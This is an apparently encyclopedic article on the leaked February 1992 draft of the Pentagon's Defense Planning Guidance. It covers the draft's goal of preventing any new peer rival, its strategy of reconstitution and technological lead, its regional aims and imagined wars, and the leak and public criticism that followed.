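# The 1992 Defense Planning Guidance and the strategy of preventing any peer competitor

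## What the Pentagon's planning guidance was, and why a new one was needed in 1992

The Defense Planning Guidance (DPG) is a classified document in which the United States secretary of defense sets out the threats and goals around which the armed services must build their budgets. The version for fiscal years 1994 to 1999 was the Pentagon's first after the Cold War. Its first objective was to stop any new rival on the Soviet scale from emerging. A draft dated 18 February 1992 leaked to the press within three weeks, and after a public row the administration of President George H. W. Bush rewrote it in milder words. Historians and political scientists still argue about the episode because the drafters were unusually plain about wanting American predominance to last. Later administrations adopted much the same aim, and it has returned since 2022 in American policy on artificial intelligence.

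In international relations, *unipolarity* is a distribution of power in which only one state is a superpower. The Cold War, with two, was bipolar, and Europe before 1914, with several great powers, was multipolar. *Primacy* is the strategy of keeping one's own state far stronger than any other. A state can become the only superpower more or less by accident, as the United States did when the Soviet Union fell apart, and must then decide how much to spend on remaining so. A *peer competitor* is a state able to challenge the leading one worldwide, as the Soviet Union did. (*Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported a similar phrase from the draft, "global competitor".) Iraq in 1990 could overrun a neighbour and threaten oil supplies, but it was far from being a peer competitor.

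Deterrence convinces a state that an attack would do it more harm than good, while *dissuasion*, in the technical sense, convinces it years earlier that there is no point in building the forces for a challenge. The 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance spoke of "deterring" competitors from even aspiring to a larger role, but "dissuading" is the better word for that aim.

### How the guidance steers money

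According to *Excerpts from 1992 Draft 'Defense Planning Guidance'*, a page from the American television documentary series *Frontline*, the Pentagon prepares a defense planning guidance every few years for military leaders and the civilian heads of its departments. They use it as a geopolitical framework for judging how large their forces should be and how much money they need.

The February 1992 draft had a policy and strategy section, which covered goals, threats and regions, and a programming section, which turned that policy into instructions for the services. The draft, circulated under the cover memo *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* (Vesser 1992), describes the programming section as "definitive guidance" for the services' Program Objective Memoranda. In these proposals, each military department lists what it wants to buy, staff and maintain over the coming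 years. The secretary's office reviews them before the administration sends a budget to Congress. The services had to read the programming section alongside separate fiscal guidance, which Cheney had published a few days earlier. Some instructions were specific, such as to plan for 12 carrier battle groups, keep one heavy division in Korea, and cut the operating and maintenance costs of new equipment to 15 percent below those of similar existing equipment. The services were never to keep a larger force than they could properly train and equip.

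Planners also had an annex of hypothetical wars, reproduced in *Defense Planning Guidance, 1994-1999* on the Black Vault, a website that collects declassified government records. The scenarios were regional and were meant as illustrations, not predictions. Planners used them to check whether a proposed programme had enough combat power, mobility, readiness and staying power.

The scenario annex explains much of the secrecy. A foreign government that read it would learn which wars the Pentagon was preparing for, and an ally might learn that American planners worried about it. But some of the secrecy had less to do with military plans. The fullest documentary account of the drafting is *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. When the Archive requested the papers, the Pentagon first withheld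 all of them as "pre-decisional", meaning that they were part of a debate that came before any decision. On appeal it released them with cuts. The censors blacked out passages that the *New York Times* had printed sixteen years earlier. From a draft of April 1992 they removed words such as Israel, Japan, India and Pakistan, all of which the Pentagon had itself published in January 1993. The scenario annex was released in 2008 with about 98 percent of its text missing, and The Black Vault obtained the full text only in July 2023.

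The National Security Archive found that the drafters believed the guidance would eventually become public and help build support for Bush's military policy. That may be why so much of the policy section reads as an argument rather than an order.

### One superpower, and calls for deep cuts

For four decades the Soviet threat had justified the size of the American military. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the Pentagon needed a new justification.

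The Gulf War had meanwhile shown the Pentagon what American power looked like without a Soviet counterweight. The historian Hal Brands (2018), drawing on newly declassified records, reports that the United States sent nearly 550,000 personnel to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, while all its coalition partners together sent 270,000. The partners contributed $53.8 billion in money and goods, about 88 percent of the American bill of $61.1 billion. Officials concluded that no other country could have led the operation and that many countries were willing to help pay for American leadership. The second conclusion was perhaps more important for the guidance, since a strategy of primacy is much cheaper if other states welcome it. In April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union ended, Cheney was already calling the United States "the one real superpower in the world".

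But at home, the victory led many people to ask why the country should pay for a military built to fight an equal it no longer had. Brands lists the cuts that candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination proposed in early 1992. Bill Clinton wanted to cut military spending by a third over five years. Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, wanted to halve it over the same period, and Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa wanted to halve it over ten years. On a budget of roughly $300 billion a year, Clinton's plan would have cut about $100 billion annually by the end, and Brown's about $150 billion. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a mainstream Washington think tank, had also suggested cuts of up to half if the Soviet threat kept fading.

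The journalist James Mann, in *The True Rationale* (2004), describes Cheney, his policy chief Paul Wolfowitz and General Colin Powell working closely together to keep the Democratic Congress from slashing the defense budget, although they disagreed on other matters. Wolfowitz later recalled another fear, that the public would want every soldier brought home and would "abandon our position in Europe".

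### The Base Force

The Pentagon already had a plan for the size of the military, called the Base Force. Powell became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, in 1989, and the plan came out of a review he led that year and the next of what the armed forces should look like as tensions with Moscow eased. It would cut personnel by about 25 percent, reduce the number of carrier battle groups and withdraw part of the American contingent in Europe. It would keep large deployments in Europe and East Asia, the aircraft and ships needed to move forces overseas, and heavy spending on military research. The word "Base" referred to a minimum below which, in Powell's words, the country "dare not go". Bush announced the plan in Aspen, Colorado, on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait.

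The 25 percent cut was in people, while the candidates' cuts of a third or a half were in dollars, so the figures are not directly comparable. A smaller force with newer weapons can cost nearly as much as the one it replaces. Still, everyone in the debate understood that the Democrats wanted to go well below Powell's floor.

Powell and his planners had set the minimum acceptable size of the military while the Soviet Union still existed. They had warned that new dominant powers might arise in important regions as Soviet strength declined, but by early 1992 a sceptic in Congress could reasonably ask why the minimum had not changed when the main enemy had disappeared. According to the draft that Vesser circulated, the plans then in force would shrink most of the military to the minimum by about fiscal year 1995, so a further large cut would take it below that level.

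The order of events gives some support to the view that officials chose the budget first and found the strategy afterwards. The Base Force dates from 1990 and the guidance from 1991 and 1992, and the programming section instructs the services to plan for the Base Force. But Bush's advisers had argued since 1989 that the United States should not pull back when the Cold War ended, so the strategic ideas were not an afterthought either. Nor was the guidance a plan for a bigger military. In the National Security Archive's reading of the papers, Cheney and his advisers assumed that spending at Cold War levels was over and looked for cheaper ways to head off future threats. They were defending a minimum level of spending as the budget fell. Preventing a rival was attractive partly because, if it worked, the country would never again have to pay for a Cold War.

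### The drafters and the draft

Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, would issue the guidance under his name. Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defense for policy, reported to Cheney and ran the Pentagon's policy office. His principal deputy for strategy and resources, I. Lewis "Scooter" Libby, directed the project. Zalmay Khalilzad headed the policy planning staff in Libby's office. Dale Vesser, a retired Army general and Libby's assistant, coordinated the writing and gathered the comments. Abram Shulsky, a career Pentagon intelligence official, drafted some of the earliest pages. Powell was outside this chain, but the guidance had to justify his Base Force, and the drafters needed his agreement.

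Work on the new guidance began while the Soviet Union still existed. On 5 June 1991 Wolfowitz was due to brief the Defense Planning Resources Board, a committee under Deputy Secretary Donald Atwood. His slides, which the National Security Archive has published, list what the guidance had to take into account: the lessons of the Gulf War, developments in the Soviet Union, other regional dangers, and the "military-technological revolution", chiefly the arrival of precision weapons. Wolfowitz's staff expected to finish in December 1991. Someone added the heading "Whither the Soviet Union?" by hand to an outline dated 27 August, days after the failed coup in Moscow.

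Vesser sent Libby the first full draft on 3 September and warned him that it was "uneven". Paul Kozemchak of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (the Pentagon's office for experimental technology) wrote a good deal of it, Shulsky wrote the overview, and Andrew Hoehn of Wolfowitz's staff wrote the closing section on strategy. The draft already contained much of the later document. Shulsky wrote that the United States "may be said to be the world's sole superpower", though events soon made his caution unnecessary. He wanted American weapons to stay a generation ahead of everyone else's, and he kept open the option of the United States acting alone. Hoehn called the overall approach a "Crisis Response/Reconstitution Strategy". Reconstitution meant the ability to rebuild large forces faster than a new rival could build its own, which the planners wanted in case they cut too far.

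The drafters missed the December deadline, but by the middle of February 1992 they had a tighter, shorter text. It called the strategy the "regional defense strategy" and put more emphasis on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 18 February Vesser sent it for comment to the civilian secretaries of the military departments, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, programme analysts and comptroller, with copies to the chiefs of the four services. The Joint Staff was to pass it on to the commanders in the field. Vesser gave everyone three days to respond. He asked them to raise only major concerns, told them that the text was already about the right length, and stressed that the guidance had to be "fiscally realistic". A week later Admiral David Jeremiah, Powell's deputy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Cheney would issue the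 guidance in early March, as Patrick Tyler of the *New York Times* reported in *Lone Superpower Plan* (1992). But one of the recipients gave Tyler a copy, and Cheney did not sign a final version until May.

Accounts differ on who wrote the February text, partly because it names no author. Khalilzad usually gets the credit, though his draft plainly built on the work of Shulsky and Kozemchak. In a memoir extract published by The National Interest, *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?*, Khalilzad recalls that his own office had the job, and that in March 1992 Cheney told him he had "discovered a new rationale for our role in the world". Frontline reported that Wolfowitz supervised the drafting, and critics have long called the text the "Wolfowitz Doctrine", but Wolfowitz told an interviewer in 2003 that he had not seen it before the newspapers did. David Armstrong, in Harper's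 (2002), proposed calling Cheney the author of this draft and the documents that followed it. Cheney did not write the draft, but there is more reason to call the policy his, since he oversaw the later rewriting closely.

The journalist Frances FitzGerald gives a different account in *Ideas Floating Free*, in which Cheney set up an interagency group in 1990 and Khalilzad was on the National Security Council staff at the White House. The declassified papers and Khalilzad's own recollection both place him in the Pentagon. Cheney did ask Wolfowitz for a revised defence strategy in early 1990, so FitzGerald may have confused that earlier effort with the guidance.

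Vesser sent out the draft that later leaked on 18 February 1992, and by Frontline's account it circulated among senior officials for several weeks. In one common retelling, Khalilzad completed the draft in March, Libby let it circulate without reading it, and it leaked within three days, but that cannot be right for this text. The National Security Archive also holds a revised draft for Libby dated 29 February, so Khalilzad may well have been working on a later version in March when the earlier one appeared in print.

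## The draft of 18 February 1992: what it proposed and how it was meant to work

The policy section that Vesser sent out begins with three American successes. The Soviet Union had fallen apart and communism had lost its worldwide appeal. The coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. In a "less visible" victory, Germany and Japan had joined a system of collective security under American leadership, a democratic "zone of peace". The draft holds that the United States could keep its new position fairly cheaply as long as the other rich countries were content with theirs. It does not take for granted that they would stay content, and much of the text concerns what to do about the possibility that they would not.

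### Two objectives and a test for regions

The copy that Vesser circulated starts from four broad national goals: the country's survival, the spread of democracy and free markets, watchfulness against threats, and support for international institutions. It turns these into two strategic objectives, which The New York Times' *Excerpts From Pentagon's Plan* (1992) reproduces almost in full.

The first objective was "to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival" as threatening as the Soviet Union had been, whether on former Soviet territory or elsewhere. To achieve it, the United States had to keep any hostile power from taking over a region with enough resources to "generate global power". The draft listed four such regions: Western Europe, East Asia, the territory of the former Soviet Union, and Southwest Asia, which in practice meant the Persian Gulf.

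The words "under consolidated control" matter most in this test. Western Europe was rich enough in 1992 to support a superpower, but a dozen friendly governments shared its wealth. One hostile government in control of the same wealth could have built a superpower. The model was the Soviet Union, which according to the draft had gained global reach by taking control of the resources on its territory. If states become superpowers by dominating their neighbours, then a country that keeps every rich region divided, or in friendly hands, will never face one. After the leak, Vesser defended the definition in a memo of 26 March, which the National Security Archive has published. He urged Libby to keep the wording because it was "as thorough and concise as any".

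Elsewhere the draft gives a broader list. The regions it calls "critical" to American and allied security include all of Europe and the Middle East, and it adds "important interests" in Latin America, Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. It aims to prevent a hostile power from dominating key regions in all of these places. This goes well beyond the original test, since few people would have argued that Oceania's resources could produce a rival on the scale of the Soviet Union.

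The drafters were also inconsistent about whom they wanted to stop, referring to a "hostile power" in one sentence and to "potential competitors", "advanced industrial nations" and "any potential future global competitor" in others. A hostile power might be Iraq or a revived Soviet Union. The advanced industrial nations were countries such as Germany and Japan, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US Seen as Only World Superpower* explained. Tyler (1992), in *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*, took the target to be "any collection of friendly or unfriendly nations". The text supports both a narrow and a broad reading, and the public criticism in March came largely from people who read it broadly.

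Inaccurate reprints have added to the confusion. Frontline's version of the first objective stops after the word "rival" without marking the cut, so the aim appears to cover rivals of any size and not only those on the Soviet scale. MERIP, a research organisation that publishes a magazine on the Middle East, made the opposite error and narrowed the text. The draft aimed to deter competitors from seeking a larger "regional or global role", but MERIP's version has only "global role". The declassified copy matches the New York Times version on both points.

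The second objective was to deal with the sources of regional conflict in ways that strengthened international law, limited violence and spread democracy and open economies. The draft Defense Planning Guidance said the United States could not be the world's policeman, but would keep "the pre-eminent responsibility for addressing selectively" the wrongs that threatened its own interests or its allies', or that could seriously unsettle international relations. Shulsky had used nearly the same phrase in the draft of September 1991. The interests included access to raw materials, above all Gulf oil, and protection against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missiles, terrorism, and drug trafficking. The two objectives were connected because a hostile power could gain control of a critical region through a regional war. Planners also expected it to be cheaper to deal with a threat while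 it was small. The draft said the country now had a chance to meet threats "at lower levels and lower costs", as long as it could rebuild its forces if a global threat returned.

### Three ways to prevent a rival

The draft lists three "additional aspects" of the first objective, each a way of persuading other states not to compete. The first two offer those states something, and the third is a threat.

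The draft first offers possible competitors security. The United States would "establish and protect a new order" that convinced them they did not need a greater role, or a more aggressive stance, to protect their legitimate interests. The reasoning is that states often arm because they fear their neighbours and have no one else to rely on. Japan, for example, had little reason to build a large military while American forces were in the region and the United States promised to defend it, and its neighbours had little reason to arm against it. If the Americans left, each country would have to consider what the others might do. The draft's passage on East Asia describes American forces as a "balancing force" that would prevent a vacuum, and the uncensored part of its section on overseas bases mentions historical suspicions, arms races and fragile regional balances.

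This strategy is expensive. The United States has to keep troops and ships abroad even when no one is threatening it, and it accepts some risk of fighting in other countries' wars. It also has to live with allies that spend less on defence than they could afford, because an ally that took over its own defence would be acquiring the forces that the strategy was supposed to make unnecessary. Low allied spending is therefore partly an intended result, although American politicians often complain about it. Washington would protect only the interests that it considered "legitimate", so a country with a different idea of its legitimate interests would get much less out of the arrangement.

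The draft also stated that, outside defence, the United States "must account sufficiently for the interests of the advanced industrial nations" so that they would not challenge American leadership or try to overturn the established political and economic order. This would presumably mean concessions on trade, money and influence in international institutions, but the draft did not specify how much was sufficient. This part of the plan depended on trade negotiators, the Treasury and Congress, over whom the Pentagon had no authority.

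The draft Defense Planning Guidance relied on military strength great enough to keep possible competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". A government thinking of building forces to match the American ones would look at the size of the lead, and the time and cost of closing it, and conclude that it could not catch up. This kind of dissuasion requires a lead that is both large and obvious, because a competitor that underestimates it may start building anyway. The United States therefore has to buy more military strength than it needs to win any war it expects to fight.

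Combining offers with a threat makes sense if Washington does not know what a possible rival wants. Reassurance should satisfy a state that arms out of fear, and superior force may discourage one that arms out of ambition. But the draft directed both at much the same countries, and American forces large enough to discourage any ambition reassure only governments that already trust the United States and alarm the rest. The National Security Archive notes that after the leak some foreign policy analysts thought the draft's "chauvinistic tone" might encourage other powers to buy advanced weapons and catch up. The plan could overcome that problem only if other governments believed that American intentions were benign, and telling them not to aspire to a larger role was a poor way to convince them.

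### Reconstitution and the warning time

The mechanism that the draft names when it describes the threat is reconstitution, the planned rebuilding of large forces. Its value was that a rival "could not hope to quickly or easily gain a predominant military position". Reconstitution was one of four elements of the strategy, along with nuclear deterrence and missile defence, forces stationed abroad, and forces ready to respond to crises. The national military strategy of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has the same four.

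The idea let the Pentagon reconcile the first objective with a shrinking budget. An American military big enough to fight another Soviet Union would have cost about as much as the Cold War one. The planners proposed to keep a smaller military, along with the things that take longest to replace. The surviving text of the censored passage mentions units in "cadre-type status", which have their officers and experienced soldiers but few others, so that recruits can fill them out quickly. It also mentions reservists whom the services could call on. Factories and weapon designs also take years to recreate.

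Suppose a rival needs *R* years from the start of its build-up to pose a threat on the Soviet scale. Washington takes *D* years to notice the build-up and accept the evidence, and then *U* years to rebuild its own forces. Reconstitution works if *U* is no greater than the warning time, *R* − *D*, and it deters only if the rival knows that Washington can rebuild in time.

The strategy that Bush announced at Aspen in August 1990 assumed about two years' warning of a global war that began in Europe. By early 1992 the planners expected much longer. The February draft called a new global challenge from the old Soviet heartland "improbable" for many years. A Russian leadership that wanted its empire back would first have to turn the country's politics in an authoritarian direction, then rebuild and redeploy its forces, which would take several years at least. According to the draft, Russia would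 need several years of preparation for even a limited attack on Western Europe. The National Security Archive's summary of a 24 March 1992 briefing paper by Andrew Hoehn and Rod Fabrycky says that the planners assumed seven to eight years of warning before a major threat emerged, and that this warning would trigger reconstitution.

Seven or eight years was probably a reasonable estimate of how long Russia would need. *D* is the harder part. A rival's early steps are ambiguous, since a government that modernises its army may be planning to dominate a region or only replacing old tanks. Rebuilding the American military would cost a great deal and would probably frighten other countries, so a president would want good evidence before ordering it. If the experts argued about the evidence for three years, the eight years of warning would become five. The planners also needed Congress to keep paying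 for half-empty units and idle production lines, which are easy to cut because the cuts do no harm at first.

### Staying a generation ahead

Technology was the other main part of the threat. In September 1991, Shulsky had wanted to keep American weapons a "generation ahead" because he thought better conventional weapons might allow the United States to rely less on nuclear ones. Precision weapons had just destroyed much of Iraq's army, and a president can use them with far less hesitation than a nuclear bomb.

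The text of the February draft that survives in Vesser's copy links staying technologically ahead of potential competitors with deterring future aggressors, and it calls for a "relentless pursuit" of innovation. It says the services should try out new technology and field it in the Base Force as well as develop it in laboratories. The draft gives similar weight to what it calls core competencies, meaning the leadership, doctrine and skills needed to master critical kinds of warfare. The Gulf War had convinced the drafters that the quality of the people using the weapons was a key reason for the victory.

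A rival can compensate for slightly better American aircraft by building more of its own. If the American aircraft are a full generation better, however, the rival has to pay for years of research before its aircraft count for much, and by then the United States may have developed something newer. That gives the rival a strong reason not to start, but only if the United States keeps replacing good weapons that no existing enemy can match. With a falling budget, each new generation also competes for money with training and troop numbers, and the same guidance forbade the services to neglect training.

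The draft Defense Planning Guidance listed the prevention of "leakage of advanced military technology and expertise" among the main American concerns in Russia, and it counted the reverse engineering of existing systems as a form of proliferation. A rival that copies does not have to repeat the leader's research, so it can catch up in much less time than the leader took to get ahead. The draft did not explain how the United States would stay a generation ahead of a competitor that was good at copying.

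### Region by region

The regional sections show what the general argument meant for particular countries.

The draft's preferred outcome for the former Soviet Union was a "democratic partnership" with Russia and the other republics. It described helping Russia and Ukraine become peaceful democracies with market economies as the surest way to stop a hostile power from regaining control of the region. In the near term, it called for these states to convert arms factories to civilian work, keep firm control of nuclear weapons, and either give them up or, in Russia's case, cut them radically. It also called for a hedge in case democracy failed. The draft accepted a nuclear force below the limits of the START treaty of July 1991, which allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. But even while seeking partnership with Russia, it called for American planners to go on aiming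 at whatever "current – and future – Russian leaders" valued most, according to a passage that the National Security Archive recovered from press reports.

In Western Europe, the draft called for NATO to remain the main instrument of Western defence and "the channel for U.S. influence". It supported European integration but said the United States must prevent "European-only security arrangements" that would undermine NATO, particularly its integrated military command. This concern fits the first objective, because a European Community with its own army and command would bring the wealth of a critical region closer to single control. But the members were all friendly democracies, so the concern makes sense only if "rival" is read broadly enough to include them.

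The draft Defense Planning Guidance went further on eastern Europe than official policy at the time. It expressed the hope that the former Soviet satellites would join the European Community as early as possible. It also suggested that Washington might give these countries security commitments like those it had given the Persian Gulf states, and that it should plan to defend them against a renewed threat from the east if NATO decided to do so.

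In East Asia, the United States was to remain "a military power of the first magnitude". The draft described the defence of South Korea as likely to be one of the most demanding tasks the forces might face. It noted that Asia had the world's greatest concentration of "traditional Communist states", a description that covers China, but the published excerpts do not name China. This omission suggests that in early 1992 the Pentagon was thinking mainly about Russia, Germany and Japan in planning to prevent another superpower.

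In the Gulf, the draft's overall aim was for the United States to remain "the predominant outside power in the region" and keep the region's oil available to itself and the West. The United States was also to prevent any single state or "alignment of powers" from dominating the region, especially the Arabian peninsula.

South Asia was not one of the four critical regions, and India was not hostile, but the draft Defense Planning Guidance still sought to "discourage Indian hegemonic aspirations" over its neighbours and the Indian Ocean. It also sought to bring India and Pakistan into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, open their nuclear sites to international inspection, and rebuild military ties with Pakistan if it settled American concerns about its nuclear programme. This is the clearest case in which the draft went beyond its own test and opposed a regional power simply because it might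 lead its region. In Cuba, by contrast, the draft addressed smaller problems, such as a repeat of the Mariel boatlift, the exodus of Cubans by sea to Florida in 1980.

### Acting alone, and the spread of weapons

The draft Defense Planning Guidance predicted that future coalitions would be "ad hoc assemblies", formed for one crisis and perhaps disbanded after it. It said that coalitions could still be useful, but that the sense that "the world order is ultimately backed by the U.S." mattered most. The United States should therefore be ready to act independently when it could not organise a collective response, or when a crisis needed an immediate one. For local conflicts that did not directly threaten American interests, the draft favoured multilateral efforts and non-military means.

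Frontline reported that the draft did not mention collective action through the United Nations. In September 1991, Shulsky had written that Washington would work through the United Nations as far as possible, while keeping the responsibility to act alone. The February draft kept the right to act alone but omitted the commitment to work through the United Nations, only a year after the Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved.

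Critics of the draft's unilateralism mostly ignored its connection to the offer of security. If the United States could act only when a coalition agreed, an ally would wonder whether help would come, and it might decide to build its own forces after all. A guarantee is more convincing if the guarantor can carry it out alone. But the same freedom allows the United States to act against its allies' wishes, and the draft offered them nothing in return that would limit it.

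The draft proposed threatening nuclear retaliation against any state that used weapons of mass destruction. Missile defences would protect against small attacks and against accidental or unauthorised launches, a danger that the planners thought had grown with the turmoil in the former Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the draft also proposed using military force, if necessary, to prevent the spread of nuclear and other such weapons.

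How far the planners meant to go with preventive strikes is uncertain, because the censors removed much of the relevant text. The National Security Archive found that the word "preempt" does not appear in anything released by 2008. A paper of 14 April 1992 on contested issues refers to "disarming capabilities to destroy", and the next words are missing. The Archive thought the missing parts might discuss preventive action against nuclear and other weapons programmes. The Monitor's report makes this more likely, since using force to stop a state from acquiring a weapon is preventive almost by definition. But "disarming capabilities" could also mean the ability to destroy an enemy's missiles once a war has begun, as American aircraft tried to do in Iraq in 1991. The planners seem to have considered preventive force, but there is no good evidence that they made it a general doctrine.

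The censors cut most of the regional sections from the February draft, but the newspaper excerpts restore about half a dozen large passages. The government's classification appeals panel ruled on 21 related papers between October 2011 and September 2012, according to a list in the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*. The list includes the paper of 14 April and the full draft of 16 April, but not the February draft as Vesser sent it out. The best available text of the February draft therefore still seems to be the version released in 2008, read alongside the newspaper excerpts.

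### Seven imagined wars

In his covering memo, Vesser promised an appendix of illustrative scenarios, but the press already had an early version. Just before he sent out his draft, Tyler reported in the New York Times that the Pentagon was working with seven imagined conflicts. According to the National Security Archive's account of his story, these included wars with Iraq and North Korea and a large European campaign against a "resurgent Russia". American forces also had to be ready for coups or instability in countries such as Panama and the Philippines. *US in search of new enemies*, an article in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left that drew on Tyler's story, adds that the Pentagon thought the last of the seven situations could arise in less than ten years.

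For decades, planners had measured their forces against a single global war with the Soviet Union. According to The Black Vault's summary of the annex, they now used a range of regional conflicts, each with a plausible threat and military objectives that the forces could achieve. The size of the Base Force was already fixed, so the scenarios were used to test whether its weapons, transport, supplies and training were adequate. A service that wanted a particular weapon could point to a scenario in which it would be needed.

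Iraq and North Korea were the main cases, and neither could have become a superpower. The Pentagon therefore measured its existing forces against medium-sized regional enemies and relied on reconstitution to meet a true peer. Green Left's figure of less than ten years for a threat of that size to arise is hard to reconcile with this plan. If the figure was right and rebuilding needed seven or eight years' notice, the warning signs might have had to appear, and Washington might have had to act on them, within two or three years of the guidance.

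The official who gave Tyler the scenarios believed that people in the military were inventing alarming wars to protect forces and weapons from cuts. That motive is plausible, since the Base Force came before the scenarios. Some Pentagon officials also had doubts, and footnotes to the final drafts in May record a disagreement about whether a major war in Europe was likely enough to plan for. But Iraq had invaded a neighbour eighteen months earlier and North Korea had a large army on a tense border, so those two cases are hard to call inventions. The official's suspicion fits the Russian case better. By May the planners were concentrating on regional wars, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Maps Post-Cold War Defense Plans* (1992) reported that the guidance Cheney signed told the services to prepare for major wars in two regions at once.

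Secrecy made these arguments difficult to settle. In the research paper *Decision-Grade*, Air Force major Harrell (2015) points out that during the Cold War everyone knew the enemy was the Soviet Union. After 1992 only people with the right clearance knew which wars justified the budget. The services had to defend their spending before Congress with general claims about "readiness", and members could see what the Pentagon wanted to buy but often didn't know why.

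### What had to be true for the plan to work

The drafters' reasoning depended on several assumptions, most of which they did not state.

The draft's strategy depends on what other governments want. The offer of security works on governments that want security, and the concessions work on those that want prosperity and a say in the rules. Some governments also want status, or control over territory they regard as their own. They may object to the existing order itself, and no acceptable amount of reassurance would remove that grievance. The strategy can still threaten such governments, but they care more about their goal than most do and so will accept greater losses to reach it.

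The drafters also assumed that democracies would not become hostile rivals, which is why a military plan included support for Russian democracy. But they did not rely on this assumption completely, because they also worried about challenges from the advanced industrial nations, all of them democracies and most of them allies. They may have expected only economic and diplomatic competition from those countries. If so, it is odd that they placed the concern under an objective about threats on the Soviet scale.

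The assumption about growth seems the weakest. The test for critical regions treats global power as something a state acquires by gaining control of other people's resources, which the American military can oppose. But a large country can also become powerful by growing rich inside its own borders. None of the three methods prevents this, and the second objective, with its open economic systems, would if anything help it. Suppose the leader's economy is ten times the size of the challenger's and grows by 3 percent a year, while the challenger's grows by 8 percent. The two economies are the same size after ln(10) / ln(1.08/1.03) years, which is about 49. If the leader's economy starts out only five times as large, this takes about 34 years.

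Decades of notice should be better than seven or eight years, but reconstitution needs a signal, and in this case there may never be one. The challenger invades no one, its trade benefits the leader too, and it does nothing in any single year that would justify rebuilding the American military. By the time it starts to turn its wealth into weapons, it may be able to do so as quickly as the United States can. The draft could have answered that such a country would have no reason to be hostile, since the open order had made it rich. The strategy would then depend entirely on the offers of security and prosperity, because by that point the threat would have lost much of its force. Only the historical record can show whether this happened in the decades after 1992, particularly with China.

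Finally, American voters and Congress had to keep paying for the forces. This was easier because the planned cost was well below that of the Cold War. But if the strategy worked, no rival would appear, and people would reasonably ask whether the forces were needed. No one could prove that a rival would have appeared without them. In February 1992 the Democratic candidates were already questioning the need for forces built to meet the Soviet threat, which, unlike a possible future rival, had actually existed.

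## The leak and the public reaction, February to May 1992

The public learned about the Pentagon's new plans from two leaks, three weeks apart. On 17 February 1992, the day before Vesser sent out the draft guidance, Patrick Tyler published the seven imagined war scenarios in the New York Times. On 20 February Barton Gellman wrote in the Washington Post about the scenario for a war with Russia. In his article Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused the Pentagon of looking for ways to justify "Cold War levels of military spending". *Pentagon plans new wars* (Marcy, 1992), a Marxist commentary published ten days after Tyler's article, called the seven scenarios a plan for world domination.

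Brands lists Kennedy's remark among the attacks on the draft guidance. But Brands's source is Gellman's article of 20 February, and no newspaper printed the draft until 8 March, so Kennedy was almost certainly talking about the scenarios. Democrats were accusing the Pentagon of protecting its budget before they had read anything about preventing rivals.

Tyler published long excerpts from the draft itself in a front-page story on Sunday 8 March. The Washington Post also obtained a copy and ran Gellman's report on 11 March.

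The two leaks had different stated motives. The official who passed on the scenarios suspected that they were a device to prevent cuts, while Tyler's source for the draft thought the debate about post-Cold War strategy should be public, according to the National Security Archive. Lobe, in *How 9/11 enabled a preconceived vision of an imperial US foreign policy*, writes that the source apparently found the draft "imperial", a stronger objection than the motive Tyler reported. The timing does suggest some unease about the text, because Cheney was expected to sign the guidance within weeks, after which it would have stayed secret.

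In *Pentagon mania*, Marcy (1992) suspected that the administration had approved the leak because, unlike the Nixon administration with the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it did not go to court. This is weak evidence, since Nixon lost that case and Bush's lawyers had little reason to try again. The Pentagon also seemed surprised by the leak. Cheney reportedly complained to aides that reporters ignored his public testimony but gave great attention to classified drafts that made the same points.

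### What the critics objected to

The best-known phrase came from Senator Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, who told the Los Angeles Times that the planners were proposing "nothing but a Pax Americana", a peace imposed on the world by American arms, as Rome had once imposed its own. Biden accepted some of the draft's goals, such as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but he objected to relying on American military power to reach them and wanted collective action through the United Nations instead. He also doubted the plan would work, because a country could be the world's superpower and still fail to keep the peace.

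Patrick Buchanan, a conservative commentator who was running against Bush for the Republican nomination, also thought the draft committed the United States to too much, but he wanted the country to pull back. According to *Lone Superpower Plan*, he called the draft a formula for "endless American intervention" in quarrels that did not touch vital American interests, and said it gave allies a blank cheque.

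Administration officials were more cautious than Buchanan suggested. Wolfowitz had said in 1991 that the popularity of the Gulf War was not a "blank check to go around the world using force", and Bush had stayed out of the war in Yugoslavia. But the draft's promise to deal "selectively" with wrongs that threatened allies gave a future president no rule for deciding which to leave alone, so Buchanan was right that the commitment had no clear limit.

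The Clinton campaign, like Kennedy, objected to the cost. George Stephanopoulos, its deputy manager, said the draft looked like "one more attempt" to find an excuse for large budgets. The suspicion was reasonable because the Base Force came first, but Kennedy exaggerated when he referred to Cold War levels. Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance*, a later profile on a website critical of American military policy, exaggerates further. It describes the draft as calling for "massive increases in defense spending", although the services had to plan for a shrinking force.

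Others objected to the draft's unilateralism. Paul Tsongas, another Democratic candidate, attacked the administration for ignoring the United Nations. His campaign manifesto proposed a "Pax Mundi", in which each country would contribute troops and money in proportion to the trade and security interests it wanted to protect, and a United Nations force would have "real teeth". A Western official called Tyler from abroad to complain that the draft contradicted the commitment to the United Nations that his government had expected after the Cold War. He said other governments were asking where they would fit in.

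Brands cites the Washington Post editors' complaint of "muscle-flexing unilateralism" as a reaction to the February draft. Their editorial appeared on 27 May, five days after Cheney signed the final version, so it is poor evidence for the mood in March. The editors may have been comparing the final version with the draft.

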